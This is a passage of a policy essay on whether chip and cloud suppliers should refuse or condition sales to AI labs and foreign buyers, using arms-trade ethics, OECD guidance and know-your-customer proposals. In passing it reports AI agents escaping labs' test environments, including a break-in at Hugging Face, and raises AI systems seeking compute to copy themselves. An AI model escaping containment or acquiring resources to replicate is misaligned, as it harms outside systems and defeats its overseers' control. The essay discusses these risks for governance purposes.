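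Nvidia has accepted one set of commitments that extends beyond exports. On 29 September 2026, its representative signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

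The reported commitments are sensible for a lab, which can do harm through its own carelessness, but they fit a chip company badly. They cover how a signatory runs itself, while a supplier contributes to the danger mainly through its choice of customers and terms. Nvidia could control its internal work perfectly, pass every audit of it and still sell to a lab that lets its agents loose on strangers. An auditor could in principle examine Nvidia's choice of customers and terms too, if Nvidia asked it to.

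In November, Nvidia's board set up a panel of this general kind. According to CBS News, it oversees the company's national security policies and its compliance with export controls. That is a reasonable response to Nvidia's troubles over China, but judging by that description, the panel would have little reason to examine a sale to OpenAI.

### Which plea is available in each sale?

In the domestic sale, nobody can invoke national defence unless the government has taken responsibility for the project. The lab's own claim to be serving the country isn't enough. The supplier has to justify the sale by the lab's ordinary benefits and its care in handling the danger. Arms sales require government authorisation because a seller who profits shouldn't be the only judge of the danger to outsiders. That reason applies just as strongly here, but this sale has no comparable authorisation process. Until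 a legislature creates one, a supplier could at least let an outsider examine its largest contracts. This is especially important for a supplier that has guaranteed its customer's rent, because it loses money if the customer slows down.

An export sale involves governments on both sides. The buyer's links to a state with a record of repression are a reason to refuse, just as they would be for rifles, and the usual arguments about leverage and revenue don't outweigh that reason. The arms model fits this check well enough that the AI OVERWATCH Act, if it passes, will adapt the review procedure for arms sales to chips. A licence is necessary, but the supplier shouldn't treat it as proof that the sale is acceptable. The officials who grant it answer to American voters and collect a tariff on the chips. The people most likely to suffer can't vote for those officials, and since June 2026 they can't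 use the old statutes to sue the supplier for aiding the repression.

Some buyers fall between private and state. Tencent is a private company that the Pentagon links to China's army, and American labs sell models to the Pentagon. The supplier should look at what the state can make the buyer do, because a private company that can't refuse its government is a state buyer for this purpose.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: Christensen's "Arming the Outlaws" is left out although the brief asks for it. The research notes say the tool barred the article and said not to seek it elsewhere, so the abstract from the second site was not used; the case for selling to a rival rests on other sources. No page was supplied for Lockheed Martin's figures, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules, the White House Accord or Cisco v. Doe (including its outcome); these need checking. -->

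## Refusing a sale when chips are scarce

An arms exporter that expects a buyer to commit serious abuses should refuse the sale. The usual excuse for selling anyway is that the buyer would get the weapons from someone else. In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, according to which a sale is permissible if the regime's victims would be no better off without it.

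A compute supplier can offer the same excuse. When chips are scarce, it can also say that if it turns a lab away, another lab will take the chips. Arms dealers seldom need this second excuse.

### What the seller has to show

Some people reject the inconsequence argument outright. Christensen discusses a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers Jim jellybeans to do the killing instead. The villager dies either way, but it still seems wrong for Jim to accept. Arms exporters can reply that Jim intends to kill, whereas they only want to be paid and would be just as happy if rebels blew up the weapons on arrival. Christensen thinks one could still accuse them of exploiting the victims' misfortune. He sets that objection aside because he wants an answer that persuades consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

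Even a consequentialist should ask for evidence that the sale makes no difference. Another willing seller isn't enough, because that seller would have to offer the same goods in the same quantity, at the same time and price. If Britain sells to Bahrain more cheaply than the United States would, Bahrain can spend what it saves on more weapons. Buyers usually have a reason to prefer one supplier, so Christensen presumes that a sale to an oppressive regime makes a difference until someone has checked. An official who approves such a sale without looking at the evidence acts badly, even if it turns out to have changed nothing.

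This burden of proof applies unchanged to chips. A supplier that says "they would have got them anyway" needs to know what its rivals could have delivered, and when.

### The insult in an offer

Christensen argues that even if the exporter has confirmed that the regime would have had the same tear gas anyway, the sale can still leave the victims worse off because it insults them. He calls this an expressed harm, which people suffer when they take someone's conduct to show that their interests count for little. It depends on how the victims can reasonably see the seller, whatever the seller thinks. In one of his examples, Carol misses Fay's birthday party because she is on holiday. But Carol is friendly with two colleagues who were suspended for homophobic remarks to Fay, so Fay takes her absence as a snub and is hurt, though Carol meant nothing by it. Similarly, a political prisoner can't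 tell an exporter that sells only when it expects the sale to change nothing from one that would sell regardless.

The insult adds to the material harm because several countries can deliver it at once. If a regime buys its tear gas from Britain instead of America, one sale replaces the other. But both countries can offer to sell, and both can invite the regime's officials to an arms fair, as Britain has done with Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. Each offer is a further insult, so Britain can't excuse its offer by pointing to America's.

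Christensen admits that this doesn't settle whether a sale is wrong, since the sale might also do some good. The insult also seems a minor part of what is wrong with arming a violent police force, since being tear-gassed is worse than being insulted by the sale of the gas. Christensen has shown that an arms sale is rarely harmless, but if the insult were the only harm, a fairly modest benefit could outweigh it. He even suggests that Britain could have removed the insult by giving a large share of the proceeds to Hong Kong's democracy movement.

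His reply applies to the export sale if the buyer's government persecutes people, but less strongly than it applies to tear gas. A dissident who hears that her government has bought AI chips can't tell whether they will run a surveillance system or a weather forecast.

The argument from expressed harm hardly applies to the domestic sale, because the lab oppresses no one. The nearest counterparts to the regime's victims are the people exposed to the lab's accidents. After the July attack, engineers at Hugging Face could reasonably have resented a supplier that sent OpenAI more chips without asking what had changed. But an expressed harm exists only if somebody notices the insult, and most of the people at risk will never hear of a particular order. Those who do will see a supplier being careless about everyone, including its own staff, which is less insulting than a sale that treats one persecuted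 group as if it didn't matter. The case for refusing a careless lab must therefore rest mainly on how the refusal affects the risk.

### Does China already have enough?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the inconsequence argument for exports in his April interview with Patel. He said China already has "plenty of compute", makes at least 60% of the world's mainstream chips, and has enough electricity to link many weaker chips to do the work of a few strong ones. He added that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of capacity, of a kind that is abundant in China.

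Patel cited estimates that China had about a tenth of America's computing power, and said that Huawei's 910C chip had a third to half the performance of Nvidia's H200. He also argued that no fixed amount of compute is "enough" for a country, because more chips let it train a better model sooner and then run more copies of it. Huang said that the United States had 100 times more compute than anywhere else, which fits Patel's point better than his own.

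Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's and yet make no difference to what China could do. Huang answered that people who can't have the better product take the only one available. That is true, but it doesn't support his position, because withholding the better chip has consequences if the substitute is worse.

The best evidence for Huang's view is how fast Chinese suppliers are growing. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The Chinese lab DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered the model on their clouds within hours of its release. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two chipmakers were likely to take a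 much larger share of the country's AI server market.

The evidence against Huang is Huawei's limited output. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions". *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that opposes the sales, estimates the 2025 figure at 805,000 AI chips, far below what Chinese customers wanted. For 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a target of roughly 750,000 units of Huawei's main new chip, which would again be too few.

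Prices support the same conclusion. In September, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting 20% to 50% more for its next chip than it had two months earlier. The cause was the cost of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese firms had been getting some of theirs through the grey market at a higher price, according to *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that, as of 25 November, no Chinese manufacturer was yet making this memory in volume. Huawei was shipping memory under its own name but hadn't said who made it.

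Huang is probably right that China has enough compute to train a dangerous model eventually. But his excuse for selling holds only if Chinese suppliers would replace the chips Nvidia withheld, and in 2026 they could have replaced only some of them. His argument gets stronger over time, because every order Nvidia refuses gives Huawei a customer and money to expand. Refusal may therefore delay a rival state by a few years without stopping it. The case for refusing is much stronger for someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that those years are decisive.

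### The next buyer in the queue

A chip supplier that refuses an order in 2026 still makes the same number of chips and sells them to someone else, whereas an arms maker that refuses an order usually makes fewer weapons, and the buyer goes to a competitor.

Chips were still scarce at the end of the year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that demand exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware. In three months Nvidia had raised its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity from $279 billion to $390 billion, mostly to secure memory. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand for AI chips remained large, according to *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

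More money won't end the shortage quickly. Wei said in January that a new factory takes two to three years to build. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes him as saying that TSMC's spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to the next. The company has since raised its 2026 budget from at most $56 billion to at least $60 billion, and left it unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Nvidia's competitors can't easily make up the difference, because they depend on the same factories. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said that every leading AI chip still goes through TSMC. He also thought that a slowdown at the labs would quickly affect chipmakers, so the shortage could end before the new factories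 open.

When a supplier refuses a buyer, who gets the chips instead depends on how it allocates its stock. Huang told Patel that Nvidia works with customers on forecasts and then fills orders "first in, first out". He said it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready, but never sells to the highest bidder. Kress's statement in November that Nvidia was absorbing higher costs to honour existing orders at the agreed price supports his claim about prices. Outsiders can't check his other claims about allocation. Huang also said that American labs hear about new chips first and get the first chance to buy them, so a customer's place in the queue doesn't depend only on when it ordered.

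### What happens to 100,000 refused chips

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the next buyer matters. Suppose the lab in the domestic sale has let its agents escape more than once, and the supplier refuses its order for *q* chips. Each chip adds a risk of *a* if that lab has it and *b* if another frontier lab does. The refused lab replaces a share *s* of the chips with extra chips that a rival supplier makes. A share *r* of the refused chips goes to other frontier labs, and the rest go to customers who endanger nobody, such as a weather service.

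The refused lab ends up q(1 − s) chips short, which lowers the risk by a × q(1 − s). The other labs gain q × r chips, which raises it by b × q × r. So refusing lowers the total risk by

q[a(1 − s) − b·r]

If s is 0.3 and r is 0.9, a lab refused 100,000 chips finds 30,000 elsewhere and goes without 70,000, while other labs receive 90,000 that they wouldn't otherwise have had. If those labs are nearly as careless, with b at 0.8a, the reduction in risk is 0.7a − 0.72a per chip refused, so the refusal raises the risk by 2% of what the original sale would have added. If they are much more careful, with b at 0.4a, the refusal lowers the risk by 34% of that amount.

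Moving chips to a safer lab can increase the danger because the labs may end up with more chips in total. Here they have 120,000 instead of 100,000, since the rival supplier made 30,000 more and only 10,000 went to harmless uses. Refusal lowers the risk only if b/a is less than (1 − s)/r, which here means that the next lab must be less than 78% as risky per chip as the refused lab.

| Situation | s | r | b | Effect of refusing on risk |
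|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage: rivals replace most of the order and no other lab is waiting | 0.9 | 0 | any | falls by 10% |
| Shortage, next lab nearly as careless | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8a | rises by 2% |
| Shortage, next lab much more careful | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4a | falls by 34% |
| Shortage, supplier sends the chips to harmless users | 0.3 | 0 | any | falls by 70% |

The first row is roughly the market Hammond had in mind, where refusing a sale does little good but no harm. During a shortage, refusing can do more good or more harm.

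The formula treats every chip as equally dangerous, although a lab 70,000 chips short may have to cancel its largest training run or may only have to run it six months late. It ignores the good that either lab would do with the chips. It also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. A refused lab might repair its test systems, or it might cut corners to catch up. A refused state might do something worse. Stratechery argues that if only America had decisive AI, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

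Nobody can measure *a* or *b* either, but the supplier only needs to know which of two labs is more careful and roughly by how much, not how likely a catastrophe is. It can learn something about this from the labs' incidents and how they responded to them.

### What one supplier can do alone

When chips are scarce, refusing one buyer means supplying another, so the supplier has to judge both. If it refuses a careless lab and then serves whoever is next in the queue, it can't know whether it has made anyone safer. The arms trade's norm is incomplete for this reason. Nvidia already passes over customers whose data centres aren't ready to receive the chips, and it could treat a lab that can't contain its own models as unready too.

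Huang told Patel that Nvidia doesn't "pick winners" among the labs it invests in, because that isn't its job and nobody can predict which will succeed. That is a sensible reason not to bet on one lab's commercial prospects, but it doesn't apply to whether a lab keeps its agents under control, which a supplier can judge from what has already gone wrong.

Threatening to refuse a sale will often reduce risk more than refusing it. Suppose the lab would halve its risk per chip to keep its place in the queue. Selling it all 100,000 chips on that condition lowers the risk by 50%, compared with 34% for sending them to the more careful lab. The shortage makes the threat effective because the lab can't easily buy elsewhere, and the supplier loses little revenue by carrying it out if another customer is waiting to pay the same price. A supplier with more orders than it can fill can hardly plead commercial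 necessity, as it could in a slump. The exception is a supplier that has invested in the customer, as Nvidia has in OpenAI.

Whether refusing the export sale helps depends on which harm the supplier is trying to prevent. If the foreign buyer would use the chips to hunt dissidents, refusing helps, because the next buyer is probably an American company that poses almost none of that danger, so *b* is close to zero. The supplier should refuse to equip a persecuting police force in any case, since selling would make it complicit even if a rival would have supplied the same chips. If the supplier fears a runaway model, *b* may be close to *a*, and refusing mainly changes which country the accident might happen in.

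### Other suppliers and competition law

A rival supplier can also undo a refusal without making any extra chips. Suppose that, besides the 30,000 new chips, it sells the careless lab 50,000 that it had planned to sell to other labs. Those labs then buy the chips the first supplier withheld, so the two suppliers have mostly swapped customers. The careless lab is only 20,000 short and the others have gained 40,000. The risk falls by just 4%, even though the labs next in line are more careful.

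Arms-exporting governments have the same problem, and they deal with it by telling one another whom they have refused. Under the European Union's 2008 rules, each government told the others when it denied a licence and explained why. If another government wanted to approve essentially the same sale within three years, it first had to consult the one that had refused. It could still approve the sale, but it had to explain why.

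Compute suppliers would benefit from a similar arrangement, but they are companies, and competition law restricts agreements between companies. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919 that a company may generally choose its own customers, as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Joint refusals are more likely to be illegal. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* in 1959, the Court let a small appliance shop sue a larger competitor and several manufacturers that had allegedly agreed not to supply it on normal terms.

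Good intentions are a weak defence. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide among themselves that competition is bad for the public. Suppliers that agreed not to sell to a careless lab would be making much the same appeal to safety. They could at least say that they were restricting one buyer's access and leaving prices alone, and courts now examine some joint refusals case by case.

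A shortage makes such an agreement look worse. In June 2026, plaintiffs in a US court accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of colluding to restrict the supply of memory chips and drive up prices, according to CNews. The accusation isn't about safety, but a lab refused by several suppliers at once could easily suspect similar collusion. Nvidia would be especially open to suspicion because it owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and would be helping to shut out one of their competitors.

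Governments could solve this by coordinating the suppliers themselves. A regulator could collect each supplier's refusals and the reasons for them, and warn the others when the same lab placed a similar order. Section 708 of America's Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether a careless AI lab would count as a defence matter. Without the government's help, a supplier can still publish the conditions under which it will refuse a lab, and its rivals may adopt the same conditions as long as each decides independently.

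## Knowing the buyer and following the goods

A supplier that attaches conditions to a sale has to find out whether the buyer keeps them. Arms exporters have long asked before delivery who the buyer is and what it wants the weapons for, and afterwards tried to find out where the weapons went. A compute supplier can copy most of these checks, but how much it learns and how it can respond depend on whether it sells chips or rents out time on them.

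### What a signed promise is worth

A signed end-use statement proves very little on its own, so the US State Department checks some foreign buyers through a programme called Blue Lantern. Its staff make these checks before the department grants a licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after the weapons arrive.

In fiscal 2022 the department started 305 of these checks in more than 60 countries, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*. It closed 226, and 67 of those (30%) had unfavourable results. The unfavourable share was above a third in fiscal 2024 and below a third a year later, according to two reports by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* and *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* respectively.

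A check can turn out badly because the foreign party never replied, or because its answers didn't match the licence application. Officials also have good reason to look hardest at buyers they already doubt. The results therefore don't mean that a third of American weapons go astray. But a signed form was not enough in these cases, and the trouble often lay in basic facts about the buyer and the deal.

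### Know-your-customer checks

Banks make a fuller inquiry of the same kind, called a know-your-customer check, in which the seller verifies who a buyer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, and keeps a record. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run such checks on customers who rent very large amounts of compute. At the time, a Chinese company that couldn't buy export-controlled chips could rent them through the cloud, and no law required an American cloud company to identify it.

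The scheme starts from a threshold, since checking everyone who rents a server would produce too much information to be useful. Egan and Heim measure compute in total operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into a number of operations without looking at the customer's data. The authors suggested starting at roughly the amount that had trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and reviewing the figure regularly, because better methods let developers do more with less. A provider would watch customers as they passed, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. For those about to cross it, the provider would have to:

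- identify the company, with proof of incorporation and lists of its directors and board members;
- identify everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, down to their dates of birth and home addresses;
- obtain a general account of what the compute is for, and details of anyone the customer sublets it to;
- look out for use that doesn't fit this account, such as training by a customer who had only planned to run finished models;
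- report customers who match a "high-risk" profile to the government;
- keep records of whom it served and whom it turned away.

A customer could match the profile because it is on an American sanctions or export list, has strong links to a country of concern, or can't explain where its money comes from.

Egan and Heim took the model from banking, and they acknowledge that it went wrong there. American banks must report cash dealings above $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money into smaller sums. Others hid behind shell companies. For the first decade or so, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

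Splitting an order is harder with compute. A large training run works best on one closely connected cluster, and a customer who wants thousands of advanced chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. A determined buyer could still divide its work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole, so Egan and Heim want providers to share information with each other. They recognise the antitrust problem, but point out that American competition authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats.

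These checks would serve the same purpose for the export sale as Blue Lantern does for weapons. The supplier needs to know whether the buyer is using an intermediary and whether the owner is a ministry. But the scheme is designed for cloud companies. Egan and Heim leave open whether it should also cover companies that sell chips or use their own, and they think extending it to them would probably need a new presidential order.

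### When everyone knows the customer

In the domestic sale, the paperwork would take an afternoon and teach the supplier almost nothing, because the supplier already knows who Anthropic is and that it wants to train large models.

The threshold is just as uninformative for such a buyer, because the cloud company knows when it signs the contract that the lab will cross it. Suppose the lab rents 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that in practice. It performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. If the threshold were 10^26 (a figure chosen for illustration), the lab would pass the 50% mark after about two weeks and cross the threshold after about four.

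Egan and Heim's high-risk profile includes requests for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. This would flag frontier labs repeatedly, because a lab that wants to outdo its rivals may make such a request every time it plans a new model. A government may well want to hear about these requests early, but it couldn't tell from the report whether the lab was careful or reckless.

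For a lab like this, the useful questions are what it will train and under what safeguards. Egan and Heim allow for such questions, suggesting that if the government made safe-development practices and cybersecurity standards compulsory, a provider could ask for confirmation that a customer follows them before letting it use the chips. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as safe, and that decision was easier to postpone in 2023 than it is after the escapes of 2026.

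A supplier can question a lab about containment without waiting for legislation. It can ask which tests give a model the means to break into other systems, whether anyone outside the team that runs those tests has tried to escape the test environment, how quickly the lab would notice an escape, and what it changed after the last one. A lab that has thought about containment should find these questions easy to answer, and a supplier that sends its own engineers to the lab has people who can understand the answers.

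A lab can give a supplier an honest answer that is wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic might have told a supplier, in good faith, that it isolated its hacking tests properly, when the tests had been misconfigured since April. This problem is worse than the one arms exporters usually face, because a buyer who plans to shoot protesters knows what it is hiding. A supplier therefore needs some evidence besides the lab's word, such as a report from an independent tester who tried to get a model out and failed. The end-use statement is still useful here, mainly as a contract term in which the lab promises to allow the test, report escapes and let the supplier act on what it learns.

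### Causing, contributing and being linked

The most detailed guidance on what to ask comes from outside the arms trade. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, adapted its general advice on responsible business to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Its committees approved the guidance in January 2026 (OECD (2026)). Due diligence here means a company's continuing work to find, prevent and answer for harm connected with its business. The OECD lists compute providers, cloud companies and chipmakers among the suppliers that should do this work.

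The guidance follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the United Nations' standard for companies. Under both, as the OECD explains, a company has to look beyond its own operations to harm connected with its business partners. What it must then do depends on how it is involved:

| Involvement | What it means | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | The company's own conduct produces it | Stop, prevent a repetition and repair the damage |
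| Contributing to harm | The company substantially helps or encourages someone else to cause it, or its conduct produces it in combination with theirs | Stop contributing, repair its share and press the other party to change |
| Being directly linked to harm | A business partner causes it, and the company's goods, services or operations connect it to the harm | Press the partner to prevent or reduce the harm |

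The OECD illustrates how a seller can contribute to harm with the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers. An employer already fined for union busting buys the software and uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because it designed a product whose intended use was likely to do damage, left out safeguards and ignored the customer's record. If a university buys the same software for a study and then secretly uses it to spy on staff, the seller hasn't contributed, because it had no reason to expect this.

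On this scheme, OpenAI caused the break-in at Hugging Face. Its suppliers were at most directly linked to it in July, because chips are not intended for harmful use and the lab had no public record of such escapes. But a company's involvement can change. In another of the OECD's examples, a company buys data from a firm that neglects its workers' mental health. The buyer is only linked to the harm at first, but may become a contributor if it keeps buying and does nothing. By the same reasoning, a supplier that kept filling a lab's orders after several escapes, without asking about them, could become a contributor and owe something to the next company whose systems the lab's agents broke into.

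For the domestic sale, this improves on the arms-trade norms. The OECD's test begins with harm, so nobody has to show first that the lab intended any wrong or was careless. The definition of an AI incident quoted in the OECD's glossary also covers harm from a system's "development, use or malfunction", so a supplier's due diligence should cover accidents in a lab's own tests as much as misuse by customers.

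The OECD advises suppliers to ask a high-risk developer which standards it has committed to, which risks it has found and ranked, what it is doing about them and by when, how it measures the results, and how it helps people it has harmed. If the answers are inadequate, the supplier can look for outside assessments while it keeps asking.

The guidance has two serious weaknesses. It is voluntary, although people can complain to contact points that governments have set up to promote the OECD's standards. It is also deliberately "risk-agnostic", leaving each company to decide which dangers matter most. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from OECD Watch, a civil-society network that tracks these standards, called the failure to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment "a serious gap". A chipmaker could follow all six steps, decide that its main risk is the water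 its customers' data centres use, and never ask about containment. But the OECD expects companies to give credible reasons for their priorities, and after 2026 that choice would be hard to defend.

### Where the chips go

Controls on diversion begin after the goods have left, and even the United States, the largest arms exporter, struggles with them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) that the State Department should improve how it investigates and reports violations by foreign partners.

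The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security oversees exports of AI chips and also licenses exports of many firearms. GAO found that the bureau had no dedicated staff for its checks on firearms abroad. It relied on colleagues from the International Trade Administration, whose main work is to promote American exports, and gave them no guidance on how to separate potentially conflicting duties. This finding doesn't show that the bureau's checks on chips are equally weak, but an office that promotes sales shouldn't also be responsible for checking whether they went wrong.

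The Bureau of Industry and Security has become tougher on companies it catches. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, across exporters of every kind. Nvidia took in that much revenue in under eight hours during the quarter to July 2026. The Bank of Boston case suggests that even a modest penalty can change behaviour when companies had expected none, but a company that expects a fine may treat it as a cost of doing business.

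Checking that chips are still where they should be is easier than checking rifles. An army spreads its rifles among thousands of soldiers, whereas 100,000 AI chips are useful for frontier work only if most sit together in a few buildings. If the buyer had passed on 5% of the chips, an inspector who asked to see 60, picked at random from the list of serial numbers, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% had gone, the inspector would need to ask for about 300. The buyer could defeat the check by forging labels or borrowing the chips back for a day, so the inspector should arrive without much warning. A rival state may not let inspectors in at all.

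A chip can also serve an unapproved user without moving. A tank is no use to a general in another country, but a company can lease its chips to somebody on the other side of the world, and an inspector would still find every chip in its place. To catch this, a supplier needs a contract that restricts subletting and some way to see who uses the machines, which is why Egan and Heim ask for details of sublessees.

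In the domestic sale, the chips are unlikely to leave the lab, because it waited months for them and wants more. A thief would gain more by copying the trained model, which is the product of all that compute and, unlike the chips, fits on a few disks. Arms-trade rules on diversion cover the goods an exporter shipped, so a supplier that copied them literally would guard the chips and not the model, which is more dangerous.

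An AI system might try to obtain compute for itself, for instance to make copies of itself, and arms inspectors have never had to consider a user of that kind. Egan and Heim warn of this in a 2023 footnote, and they want providers to verify that each customer is a real legal entity. The warning looked rather speculative at the time, but agents have since got out of several labs' tests, so cloud companies now have a stronger reason to check.

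### Four jobs for a cloud company

A company that rents out compute keeps the chips, so it doesn't have to trace where they went. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that this puts cloud companies in a good position to help regulators, much as airlines check passports and banks look for laundered money. This table shows the four roles they describe. The last column, on what a company that sells chips outright could do, is not from their paper.

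| Role | What a cloud company can do | What remains for a chip seller |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data in its buildings and networks against theft and attack | Build security features into the chip and advise on their use |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used how much compute, and when | Keep records of who bought which chips |
| Verifier | Confirm who the customer is and check some facts about its work | Check the buyer before delivery, and later only by agreement |
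| Enforcer | Limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules | Withhold support, updates and the next order |

As securer, the cloud company protects models from theft, a risk that ordinary diversion controls miss. Its records would be most useful after an attack, when investigators want to connect it to a customer. Heim and colleagues designed their larger scheme to build on an American executive order that would have made providers identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a supplier can still do much of this work under its own contracts.

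Some labs run their own data centres, and some cloud companies, such as Google, train frontier models themselves. Heim and colleagues say that such a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its work internal. They are right, but a company is unlikely to enforce the rules strictly against itself, because it can hardly threaten to cut off its own compute.

### What a meter can't show

Heim and colleagues think a provider could learn, from data it largely has already, roughly what kind of work a customer is doing, such as training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. The provider can't tell which data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless it sees the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which processes data so that even the machine's owner can't read it, will eventually let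 customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

This leaves out most of what a worried supplier wants to know. Two labs could use the same number of operations, one in a sealed test system and the other in one with a route to the internet, and their meters would read the same. A training threshold would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were being tested, not trained. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small models are dangerous too, including ones that could help with biochemical weapons, and leave these to other safeguards.

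Even what a provider can detect from metered usage will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 10,000 customers use enough chips to be worth watching, and five of them are secretly training a frontier model. If the provider's software spots 95% of such runs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 105 customers, of whom about 100 are innocent. A flag is therefore a better reason to call the customer than to cut off its service. Egan and Heim want providers to use these signals in roughly this way.

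### Who else gets to look

Customers rent computers on the understanding that the provider won't read their files. A check that depends on reading them would drive away hospitals and banks as well as labs, and perhaps send some to countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim propose using only billing records and the layout of the cluster, which the provider already knows. This addresses the worry about files well, but questions about containment require more information than billing records provide.

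These questions are especially delicate when the supplier is also a competitor. Google provides chips to Anthropic and trains models against it. If Google could demand a full account of Anthropic's next training run on safety grounds, it would also learn a lot that is unrelated to safety. The OECD says that confidentiality can legitimately limit what a company discloses, but that the company should still make a good-faith effort to communicate. It suggests disclosure under non-disclosure agreements or to a trusted outside body. The second option is better here, because an independent assessor could examine the lab's safeguards and tell the supplier whether they meet the agreed standard without revealing how the model works.

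The harder objection is that once providers identify customers, record their use and can cut them off, officials may want those powers used for other purposes. The high-risk profile is already open to some abuse. It includes companies whose directors or senior managers currently have ties to research institutions in a country of concern, and because AI research is so international, this could lead to suspicion of people based on where they come from. The profile now covers a few companies with enormous bills, but a later government could lower the threshold until it covered a newspaper or a political campaign.

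The Pentagon has already acted against one American lab, Anthropic, in a dispute over military use. If cloud companies had been required to suspend any customer whenever an official told them to, the Pentagon could have stopped Anthropic's work before a judge had reviewed the case.

The objection is therefore a reason to limit the scheme. It would be decisive against continuous inspection at every provider, but it is much weaker against a law that sets a high threshold, confines reports to listed facts, requires a court's approval before officials get more, and lets the customer appeal. Banks report far more about ordinary people than this scheme would report about anybody. That comparison may not reassure people who object to the banks' duties, but a lab that trains a model able to break into other people's computers has a weaker claim to be left alone than someone who deposits cash.

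### Stopping the service

An arms exporter that learns of an abuse can cancel the next shipment, withhold spare parts and complain, and a chip seller has much the same options. The OECD recommends that companies use whatever leverage they still have after a sale, such as customer support and updates, and that they tie long-term contracts and future orders to the customer's conduct. Putting conditions on future orders is probably the most effective of these measures during a shortage.

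A cloud company can cut off a customer's computing within minutes, which is the strongest reason to treat renting and selling differently. But cutting off everything would often be a mistake, because by 2026 many businesses depend on the labs' models, and an abrupt shutdown could leave a hospital without software it uses every day. If the danger lies in a test or a training run, the provider should stop that and leave the finished models running for customers. It can usually tell the two apart because the lab tends to run them on different clusters and with different patterns of use. The OECD treats ending a relationship as a last resort after attempts at improvement have failed, unless the harm is too severe, and it lists temporary suspension among the milder steps. This order makes sense for a careless lab that can repair its test systems, but the harm is severe enough to justify leaving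 at once when the customer is a police force that tortures people.

The contract has to allow for suspension in advance. A provider that suspends a customer without a clear right may face a large claim for damages, so its lawyers will advise it to wait. It may also be reluctant to lose the revenue if the lab is one of its biggest customers. It would help if the contract specified what triggers a suspension (for instance, an agent reaching an outside system without permission), who decides, and what the lab must show before the service resumes.

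Suspension also comes too late for a model that the customer has already trained and copied to its own machines. The cloud company can refuse to supply more compute, but it can't take the model back. Christensen's comparison of renting compute to lending jets therefore holds only while the danger lies in running the machines. Once the customer takes away a finished model, the supplier has given it something more like rifles.

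### Telling the public

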